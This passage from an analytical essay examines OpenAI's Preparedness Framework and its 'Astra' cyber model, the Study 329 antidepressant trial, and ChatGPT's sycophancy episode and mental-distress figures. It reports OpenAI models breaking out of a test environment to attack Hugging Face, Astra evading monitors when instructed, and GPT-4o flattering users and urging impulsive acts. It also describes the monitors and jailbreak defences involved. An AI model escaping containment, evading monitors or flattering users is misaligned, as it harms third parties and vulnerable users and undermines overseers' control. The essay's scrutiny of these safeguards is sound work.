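OpenAI's explanation is that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead addresses them by setting rules for how its models behave, restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations. Monitoring how people use a product probably catches propaganda campaigns better than testing it before release. But a usage policy applies only after launch, so it cannot delay a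 release the way a tracked category can.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument entirely unpersuasive. He agreed that persuasion needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also noted that the first version's Critical threshold for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could talk laboratory or bank employees into helping an attacker, so it might well cause severe harm even by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI could have kept the category for that extreme case, or moved it to the research list, as it did with nuclear weapons.

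OpenAI was also more flexible about self-improvement than about persuasion. It tracks a model's ability to speed up AI research because faster research could bring new dangers sooner than the company can detect and control them, and it describes the consequences as hard to predict. This path to harm is at least as indirect as the one from persuasion to mass death. OpenAI may still be right that self-improvement is the greater danger, but it used judgment to reach that view, and its criteria gave it wide discretion.

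Dropping persuasion suited OpenAI commercially. Under the first version, the company could not release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards, and in 2024 it had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, one level below "high". Persuasiveness is hard to remove from a model without losing some of the fluency that customers pay for. But this is evidence of the fourth grade, suggestive timing, and does not show that OpenAI made the change to protect its releases. A company that sincerely wanted to concentrate on mass-casualty risks might have made the same change.

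### Manipulation returns in a second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. Its definition of harm follows the Californian law and sets a much lower bar than the first document, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

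So OpenAI has brought persuasion back only in part. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three risks, but it describes none for manipulation and has set no threshold for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

European rules are the most likely reason persuasion returned to OpenAI's list. The list includes all four risks that companies signing the safety chapter of the Code must assess. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it in 2025, and following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. The European position was uncertain when OpenAI dropped persuasion. Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried that April that the latest draft of the Code had made tests for disinformation and harm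 to democracy voluntary.

Safety work at other AI companies also focuses on some harms more than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It compared research from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with research from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, while their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The study found large gaps in research on misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false statements by models, copyright, and uses in healthcare and finance.

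Several of those neglected subjects could expose a company to lawsuits or require changes to a popular product, so companies have a reason to avoid them. However, the study counted only published papers, and a company may investigate such problems privately because the work uses customers' conversations. The study also linked researchers' employers to the topics they chose, whereas the studies of industry funding in medicine link sponsors to favourable results. Researchers at AI companies may prefer problems they can solve by training a better model.

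OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. One of its definitions of AGI was openly commercial. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft would then lose access to newer technology. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they amended the deal again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The profit test now seems to have little practical effect.

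### The marginal risk clause

OpenAI takes account of competitors in the Preparedness Framework too, in a clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model at one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

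1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but repeated decisions could steadily weaken OpenAI's safeguards. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from an unprotected model, blocking it in ChatGPT stops few of them and mainly inconveniences people who defend computer systems. But suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI stood at 8 and a rival released a similar model at 3. The third condition would let OpenAI drop to just above 3, and if another rival then released a model at 2, OpenAI could drop again. The least careful rival would determine OpenAI's minimum level of safeguards, even though OpenAI would always stay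 above that rival. The first condition might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has adopted comparable clauses.

OpenAI's internal advisers also take rivals into account when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor they consider is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions do not apply to that judgment, so a rival's carelessness could influence it without any public announcement. The thresholds are less exposed to rivals' behaviour. OpenAI measures the High level for biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a model isn't classified as less dangerous because a competitor has released a similar one.

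The clause falls just short of evidence of the third grade because OpenAI has said that competition could drive a change, not that it has. OpenAI also did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

### What OpenAI had promised for a Critical model

In each tracked category, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

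In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. The example safeguards in the framework's appendix cover only the High level. For the Critical level, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI had not stated how certain it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

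### From the warning to the release

In the first serious incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its research while it improved security.

Around the same time, the company changed who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, before a planned share listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, so they partly disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

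On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

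OpenAI slowed down, although its framework called for a halt. It had two defences: it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it might be, and the security controls it listed that day could count as a start on specifying the missing safeguards. But the framework also calls for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, and OpenAI had not published a Critical standard, so no one could compare the new controls with it.

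OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. New monitoring systems used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitored. If they raised the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

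OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described as a rewrite. OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to publicly slow a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the longest pause did not delay the version OpenAI was about to sell, though the two-week pause did interrupt some of that version's training. Astra went on general release on September 3.

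### Was Astra really Critical?

The main evidence was an experiment in which Astra attacked real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the model received source code, standard research tools and a goal, and could direct up to 64 copies of itself. Human experts supervised it but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a widely used web browser and escaped the barrier that normally contains such attacks. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

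The security company Irregular, an outside tester, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's detailed examples covered one browser and one operating system. A company determined to stay below the threshold could have argued for a High rating on this evidence.

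OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which is good evidence that it did not bend this result to avoid delay. It also accepted real restrictions on the product, which would not have been necessary if it only wanted to advertise the model's capability by calling it dangerous. That motive is the one suggested by the cynical reading of AI leaders' warnings that Hiscott mentioned.

### Which safeguards, and who approved them

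OpenAI specified safeguards against people using Astra to attack others and against Astra attacking someone without authorisation. It announced the controls on internal work in August, described the main protections for release on September 1 and published a fuller account with the model two days later.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added systems that block harmful answers, and reserved the most advanced hacking help for vetted users. When users asked for a small working attack to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the requests under standard access and 92 percent under the access for vetted defenders. The evidence on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 percent, but OpenAI had built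 the set from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, which put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. More useful evidence comes from four outside companies, which tried to find serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI relied on training to guard against unauthorised actions, and on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause its work. The company admitted that the monitor might miss bad behaviour or step in too late. It also wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI reported that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor, so the monitor should have fewer violations to catch.

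OpenAI alone judged all this sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, made a recommendation, and the company's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decided. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Outside organisations tested particular abilities and safeguards, but none could stop the release.

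### The costly pauses and the quick release

The pauses are the best evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI. The company gave up weeks of training and much computing power while competitors kept working, and it says the security work caused great cost and delay. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) stressed that OpenAI did not just ship the model after reaching its conclusion. But OpenAI tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, not to Astra's danger level. Its models had broken into another company's systems and it was reportedly planning a share listing, so it had strong business reasons to improve security even without the framework.

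The quick release doesn't show bad faith either. OpenAI began strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards well before August, in February, when it released the first model it treated as High. It had also treated Astra as possibly Critical for almost four weeks, so the two days between designation and release are a poor measure of how long the work took.

The order of events is more troubling than the speed, because outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI set its pass mark for Astra before or after it knew what the safeguards could do. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number. OpenAI published no Critical standard before it tested Astra's safeguards. It announced the safeguards and its own favourable verdict together, and released only a summary of the internal report behind that verdict. Astra had no public equivalent of the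 analysis plan that the FDA wants to see before a drug trial starts. OpenAI's pass mark may still have been demanding. No published document shows that commercial pressure influenced the verdict, so the evidence for that remains of the fourth grade.

By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published the rewritten framework. OpenAI's November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, explains how the company contains, tests and monitors its models, but OpenAI did not present it as a new version of the framework. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model without the update it had expected to make first. The next Critical threshold to be crossed may be in biology, where the 2025 framework also calls for a halt. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses that threshold.

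## Study 329: how an antidepressant trial recorded its harms

Study 329 tested paroxetine (Paxil) in depressed teenagers. It is a well-documented example of how a suicide attempt can become hard to recognise by the time a trial's results appear in a medical journal. SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial, and lawsuits have since made many of the company's documents public.

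### The planned outcomes and the published ones

Twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. According to GSK's synopsis, this phase ran from April 1994 to May 1997. The trial excluded teenagers who had a definite plan for suicide or had attempted it during their current episode, so its patients should have been at lower risk than many of those doctors treat.

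The two primary outcomes in the company's trial protocol were the average fall in total score on the Hamilton depression scale and the share of patients who responded. Patients counted as responding if their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Secondary outcomes included changes on a diagnostic interview, the clinician's overall impression, questionnaires about independence, self-image and health, and relapses during a six-month continuation. Under the protocol, a four-point advantage over placebo counted as large enough to matter clinically.

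Paroxetine fell well short of that. Scores dropped by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Paroxetine's 1.6-point advantage over placebo is an effect size of 0.2, based on the standard deviation of 8 that the company found midway through the trial. About 67 percent of patients responded to paroxetine and 55 percent to placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on the planned secondary outcomes either.

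In *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001) still concluded that paroxetine was effective. They described the planned primary outcomes correctly and printed both failures in a table, but they based their conclusion on four other results. For one of these, they counted only patients whose final score was 8 or below, and they called this the "primary outcome measure". The narrower definition removed three responders from the paroxetine group and eight from the placebo group. This widened the gap between the groups from 12 to 17 percentage points and lowered the probability of seeing such a gap if the drug had no effect from 11 percent to 2 percent. The other three favorable results came from two single questions about depressed mood and the share of patients whom clinicians rated as much or very much improved.

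The two sides disagree about when the company chose these measures. Keller and colleagues wrote that they had declared their extra depression measures in advance, and the company's internal report mentions an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If that plan existed, it would be a fair defence, because the company would have picked the measures before it could know which ones favoured paroxetine. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), who reanalysed the original data in *Restoring Study 329* in the BMJ, could not find the plan and never received it from GSK despite repeated requests.

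The company's report compared each drug with placebo on 28 measures. At the usual cut-off of 1 in 20, a useless drug would differ from placebo on one or two of them by chance. Paroxetine beat placebo on four, and its result on one of the mood questions was strong, so it may have lifted mood a little. But Le Noury and colleagues maintain that none of the four results stands up to scrutiny. Even if one did, a better answer to a single question is a much smaller improvement than the trial was designed to detect.

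### The 1998 memo and the sales campaign

In October 1998, well before the paper on Study 329 came out, SmithKline Beecham's medical affairs team circulated a position paper on the study and on Study 377, a second failed trial in teenagers. The team acknowledged that Study 329 had not shown a significant difference from placebo on its primary measures. But it said that a statement on the drug's label that the trials had not shown a benefit would be "commercially unacceptable" because it would damage paroxetine's profile. The company decided to keep both trials from regulators and to publish only Study 329. Such selective publication was common among antidepressant trials.

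The Canadian Medical Association Journal published the memo in 2004. GSK replied that the memo drew an inappropriate conclusion and that the company had followed all the rules for submitting safety data. The memo is still evidence of the first grade because it shows employees weighing sales against disclosure and choosing sales, though it does not show what the 2001 paper's academic authors intended.

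Those authors' contribution is also disputed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft from a summary of the company's report, with limited input from the named authors. The published paper thanks the writer for "editorial assistance". The authors deny that the paper was ghostwritten, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The paper states that each of them had access to the data and approved the manuscript.

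A leading journal rejected the paper in 1999. Reviewers at the journal that accepted it, the Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, also had doubts, and one commented that the results did not clearly demonstrate efficacy. The public did not hear about these doubts. In Brown University's *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), Martin Keller, the lead author, called the trial the first substantial evidence of a safe and effective antidepressant for adolescents. A month later, GSK told its sales representatives that the drug showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in this age group.

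The FDA had not approved paroxetine for adolescents, so GSK could not legally promote it for them, though doctors could still prescribe it. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) points out that an FDA reviewer described Study 329 as a "failed trial" in 2002. That year, according to New York's attorney general, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents.

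### From a clinician's notes to a published table

At the weekly visits, clinicians were supposed to ask an open question, such as whether the patient had felt different in any way since starting treatment. They wrote down any harmful event in their own words, rated its severity and judged whether the drug had caused it. These notes went into case report forms, which ran to about 77,000 pages for the whole trial.

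Someone then had to copy the events from the patients' forms into the company's listings. Le Noury and colleagues read the forms of 93 patients and found events missing from the listings. For the 31 paroxetine patients in this group, the listings omitted 23 of 159 events (14 percent), including 12 psychiatric events. The listings also omitted 13 percent of the events for the placebo patients in the group, so careless copying probably explains the omissions better than a wish to protect paroxetine.

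The next step was coding, in which coders translate clinicians' notes into standard terms from a dictionary before anyone counts them, because one clinician may write "very low" and another "felt awful". The protocol didn't specify a dictionary, and SmithKline Beecham used its own, adapted from one of the FDA's. That dictionary put suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", which most doctors would take to mean rapid mood swings, and aggression under "hostility". MedDRA, the international dictionary that Le Noury and colleagues used, has plain terms such as "suicidal ideation" and "attempted suicide".

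"Emotional lability" was a terrible label for a suicide attempt, but it came from a coding dictionary that the company was using generally at the time and had not written for Study 329. The label alone is weak evidence at best that anyone meant to hide something.

The 2001 paper then grouped the labels by body system. It put emotional lability under "nervous system", together with headache and dizziness, which are common on any pill. Patients on paroxetine had 115 nervous system events and patients on placebo had 65, so the rate per patient was about 1.7 times as high on the drug. Without headache and dizziness, the counts are 61 and 15, and the ratio rises to 3.8. The remaining events still include sleepiness and tremor as well as emotional lability and hostility, so the ratio for psychiatric harm alone could differ.

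The published table also left out any event that affected fewer than 5 percent of patients in every group. For paroxetine, the cut-off meant five patients. If 12 patients were agitated and coders put four under each of three labels, all 12 could be left out. Emotional lability did pass the cut-off, with six patients on paroxetine, three on imipramine and one on placebo. Readers could see the number but had little reason to worry about it.

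Judgments about cause made paroxetine look safer still. Keller and colleagues reported serious events in 11 patients on paroxetine, five on imipramine and two on placebo. Of the 11 on paroxetine, ten had psychiatric events and seven went to hospital. According to the paper, the treating investigators attributed only one of the 11 events, a headache, to the drug, so "causality cannot be determined conclusively". But if paroxetine were as safe as placebo, chance would produce a split as uneven as 11 to 2 in only about two trials out of 100.

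In July 1999 a company scientist added a paragraph to an earlier draft listing headache, worsening depression, emotional lability and hostility as related or possibly related to treatment. The final version kept only headache on that list. The drafts don't show why the others were removed, so they are weaker evidence of commercial influence than the 1998 memo.

### Three counts of suicidal behaviour

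Le Noury and colleagues compared the number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in the 2001 paper, in the company's own report and in their reanalysis:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis more than doubled the paroxetine count, partly because it included the days when patients were tapering off the drug, which the company had assigned to the continuation phase. Paroxetine patients seem to have fared badly while tapering. The reanalysis found 15 psychiatric events among 19 of them, eight of which were severe.

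The number of placebo patients with suicidal behaviour doubled as well, so by either count it was about five times as common on paroxetine as on placebo. A reader who knew what "emotional lability" meant could have found the warning sign in the 2001 paper. Keller and colleagues explained the term once, in a parenthesis in the passage on serious events.

The higher count also depends on judgment. Le Noury and colleagues coded the events without knowing which drug a patient had taken, but they acknowledged that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and named three such cases. They read only a third of the case report forms, chiefly those of patients who had dropped out, because GSK let them view the pages only one at a time through a remote connection. Two of the team also had interests opposed to GSK's. They disclosed that David Healy had been an expert witness for people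 suing GSK over paroxetine and that a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse company documents. They published their coding and data tables, so others can check their work.

GSK maintained that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". The paper's explanation for the weak result was that patients on placebo improved a lot, perhaps because everyone received weekly supportive sessions and many were only moderately depressed. That improvement could well have masked a small benefit from the drug. But the FDA's review found that all three placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine in depressed young people had failed on their primary measures, so bad luck in a single trial is not a convincing explanation.

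### The lawsuits and the warning

In 2003 British regulators reviewed GSK's trials in young people. They found no evidence that paroxetine worked for depression in this age group and good evidence that it increased suicidal behaviour. They and the FDA advised doctors not to prescribe it to patients under 18. GSK told European regulators in *Seroxat Article 31* (2004) that "possibly suicide-related events" were more common on paroxetine than on placebo in its paediatric trials. GSK has said that the increase became apparent only when it combined the data from all nine trials.

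New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in June 2004. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts that the state accused GSK of suppressing and misreporting data to make the drug seem safe and effective for depressed children. GSK settled for $2.5 million and promised to make its trial data accessible. Le Noury and colleagues later used the full report of Study 329 from the company's website.

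GSK and other companies had coded the same kinds of events under different terms, so the FDA had suicide experts assembled by Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing who had taken a drug. The agency then pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 percent of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent on placebo, or one extra patient for every 50 treated. No one in these trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants, and in 2007 it extended the warning to patients aged 18 to 24.

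In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents. The government also alleged that GSK had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article, the 2001 paper. The settlement covered other drugs as well, so only part of the $3 billion related to Study 329.

### Whether the warning reduced needed treatment

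Many psychiatrists feared that the warning would frighten families and doctors away from drugs that depressed teenagers needed. In 2014 Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the BMJ that, after the warnings and the news coverage, antidepressant use among adolescents in a group of American health plans fell almost a third below its earlier trend. The researchers used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts, and these poisonings rose by about a fifth. The number of suicides did not change. Critics replied that this measure of attempts is poor because it includes accidents and misses most attempts.

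The argument continues. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) conclude that antidepressants seem to protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among younger patients, though they accept that concerns about the drugs in children are legitimate. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the warning, which is about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Suicide is rare enough that short trials with a few thousand patients could easily miss a rise or fall in deaths.

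The boxed warning also covers drugs that differ a lot in how well they work. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, cites pooled results from 5,260 depressed young people in which fluoxetine had an effect size of 0.51 against placebo, with a wide margin of error that excluded zero (0.03 to 0.99). Paroxetine's effect size was 0.16, with a margin of error running from a large benefit to a moderate disadvantage. Teenagers who went without one of these drugs because of the warning probably lost little if it was paroxetine, but may have lost a useful treatment if it was fluoxetine.

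### The paper's status in 2025 and 2026

For two decades, critics have been asking the journal to retract the 2001 paper. *U. will not back retraction of prof's study* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2013) reported that the editor refused in a letter of December 2012. The journal's editors have argued that they have no grounds for withdrawing the paper because its table includes the negative results. This argument is weak because most doctors read a paper's conclusion and few check its table against the protocol.

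On September 8, 2025, the lawyer George Murgatroyd, who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. Three weeks later the journal attached an expression of concern, its first formal mark on the paper in 24 years. The journal wrote in the notice that people had raised concerns and that a review was under way, but it did not specify the concerns. Retraction Watch reported that other publications had cited the paper 451 times by then, some of them approvingly.

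A judge dismissed the suit on March 24, 2026, because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article is a consumer product under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. Murgatroyd may file again with a different argument, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal did not appear to have announced the result of its review by early December 2026, and the paper remains in print with its original conclusion.

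## ChatGPT and users in mental distress: counting harm in a product

In April 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on whether users liked its answers, and the chatbot began to flatter them. The company withdrew that version within days. It has since begun estimating how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and testing how its models respond to them. OpenAI chose the categories, the detection method and the tests, much as SmithKline Beecham chose the dictionary that classified suicide attempts as "emotional lability".

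### The update that users liked

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT that spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI adjusts such a model by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

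A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if the main signal carries 80 percent of the weight, but loses by 0.75 to 0.65 if the two are weighted equally. OpenAI did not give its real weights.

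The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of helping them). OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but models did not have to pass a test for sycophancy or emotional reliance before release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

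OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised that problems with a model's personality could block future launches even when user tests looked good.

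This admission comes close to evidence of the third grade. OpenAI said that user approval decided the launch, but it did not say that it wanted approval for revenue or to keep up with competitors. It is reasonable to test whether people like a product, but this would be an odd primary outcome for a drug trial, because patients can like a pill that harms them.

*Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) claims that OpenAI released the update despite internal warnings because it would bring users back more often each day. The commentary cites newspaper reports and quotes no internal documents, so the motive remains an allegation.

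### GPT-4o returns

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and said it would make GPT-5 warmer. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

The GPT-4o that OpenAI brought back was not the April version it had withdrawn. Still, by October OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4o handled distressed users worse than an updated GPT-5 did, and subscribers could still choose it. The company partly addressed this by redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Psychiatric Times presents the episode as proof that growth wins whenever it conflicts with safety. OpenAI surely considered keeping subscribers, but abruptly removing a chatbot can also distress people who have become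 attached to it, so a company concerned only with their welfare might have brought it back for a while too.

### How many people OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, gave estimates for three kinds of distress. The first is possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally elevated mood and activity). The second is suicidal thoughts and plans. The third is emotional reliance, where users may be attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

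To turn the rates into numbers of people, Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given earlier that month. For suicidal planning, the 0.15% rate works out to 1.2 million people a week (800,000,000 × 0.0015).

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
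|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same week sounds very different depending on the unit. One message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which sounds negligible, but so did one user in about 1,400, which comes to more than half a million people. The shares differ because a person in crisis also sends ordinary messages, and because other users send so many. The two are related as follows:

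share of messages ÷ share of users = flagged messages per flagged user ÷ average messages per user

For psychosis or mania, the left side is 0.01 ÷ 0.07, or one-seventh. If the average user sent 21 messages that week, the average flagged user sent only about three that showed these signs. Counting messages makes the problem look smaller when people mention a crisis only briefly. Counting users gives a better estimate of how many people may need help, while counting messages shows how often the model has to respond well.

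The suicide figures cannot be compared in this way, because OpenAI used two definitions. The user figure includes only people with explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If OpenAI had applied the wider definition to users, it would have counted more than 1.2 million people, perhaps many more.

The three groups also can't simply be added together, because OpenAI notes that some users belong to more than one. The total is therefore below their sum of 2.96 million people, but at least 1.2 million, the size of the largest group. These figures cover one week. The yearly total is about the same if the same people return in distress every week, but far larger if many of them are new each week.

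Detection errors also matter a lot when a condition is rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are in danger, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. That adds 999 false alarms, so more than half of its 1,899 alerts will be wrong. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It also says later figures may not be comparable with these, which would make it hard to judge the company by how its figures change over time.

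The rates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be psychotic or suicidal whatever the chatbot does, and some may have come to it for help. OpenAI's count has no comparison group like the placebo patients in Study 329.

OpenAI's commercial interest is more direct in emotional reliance than in the other two categories, because a person who prefers ChatGPT to friends is probably a loyal customer. OpenAI has to separate "healthy engagement" from worrying attachment, and a narrower definition of worrying attachment would leave more heavy users out of the count. Nothing published shows that the company drew the line with its revenue in mind, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, which it could have avoided if it only wanted to protect heavy use.

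### The clinicians and the reported improvement

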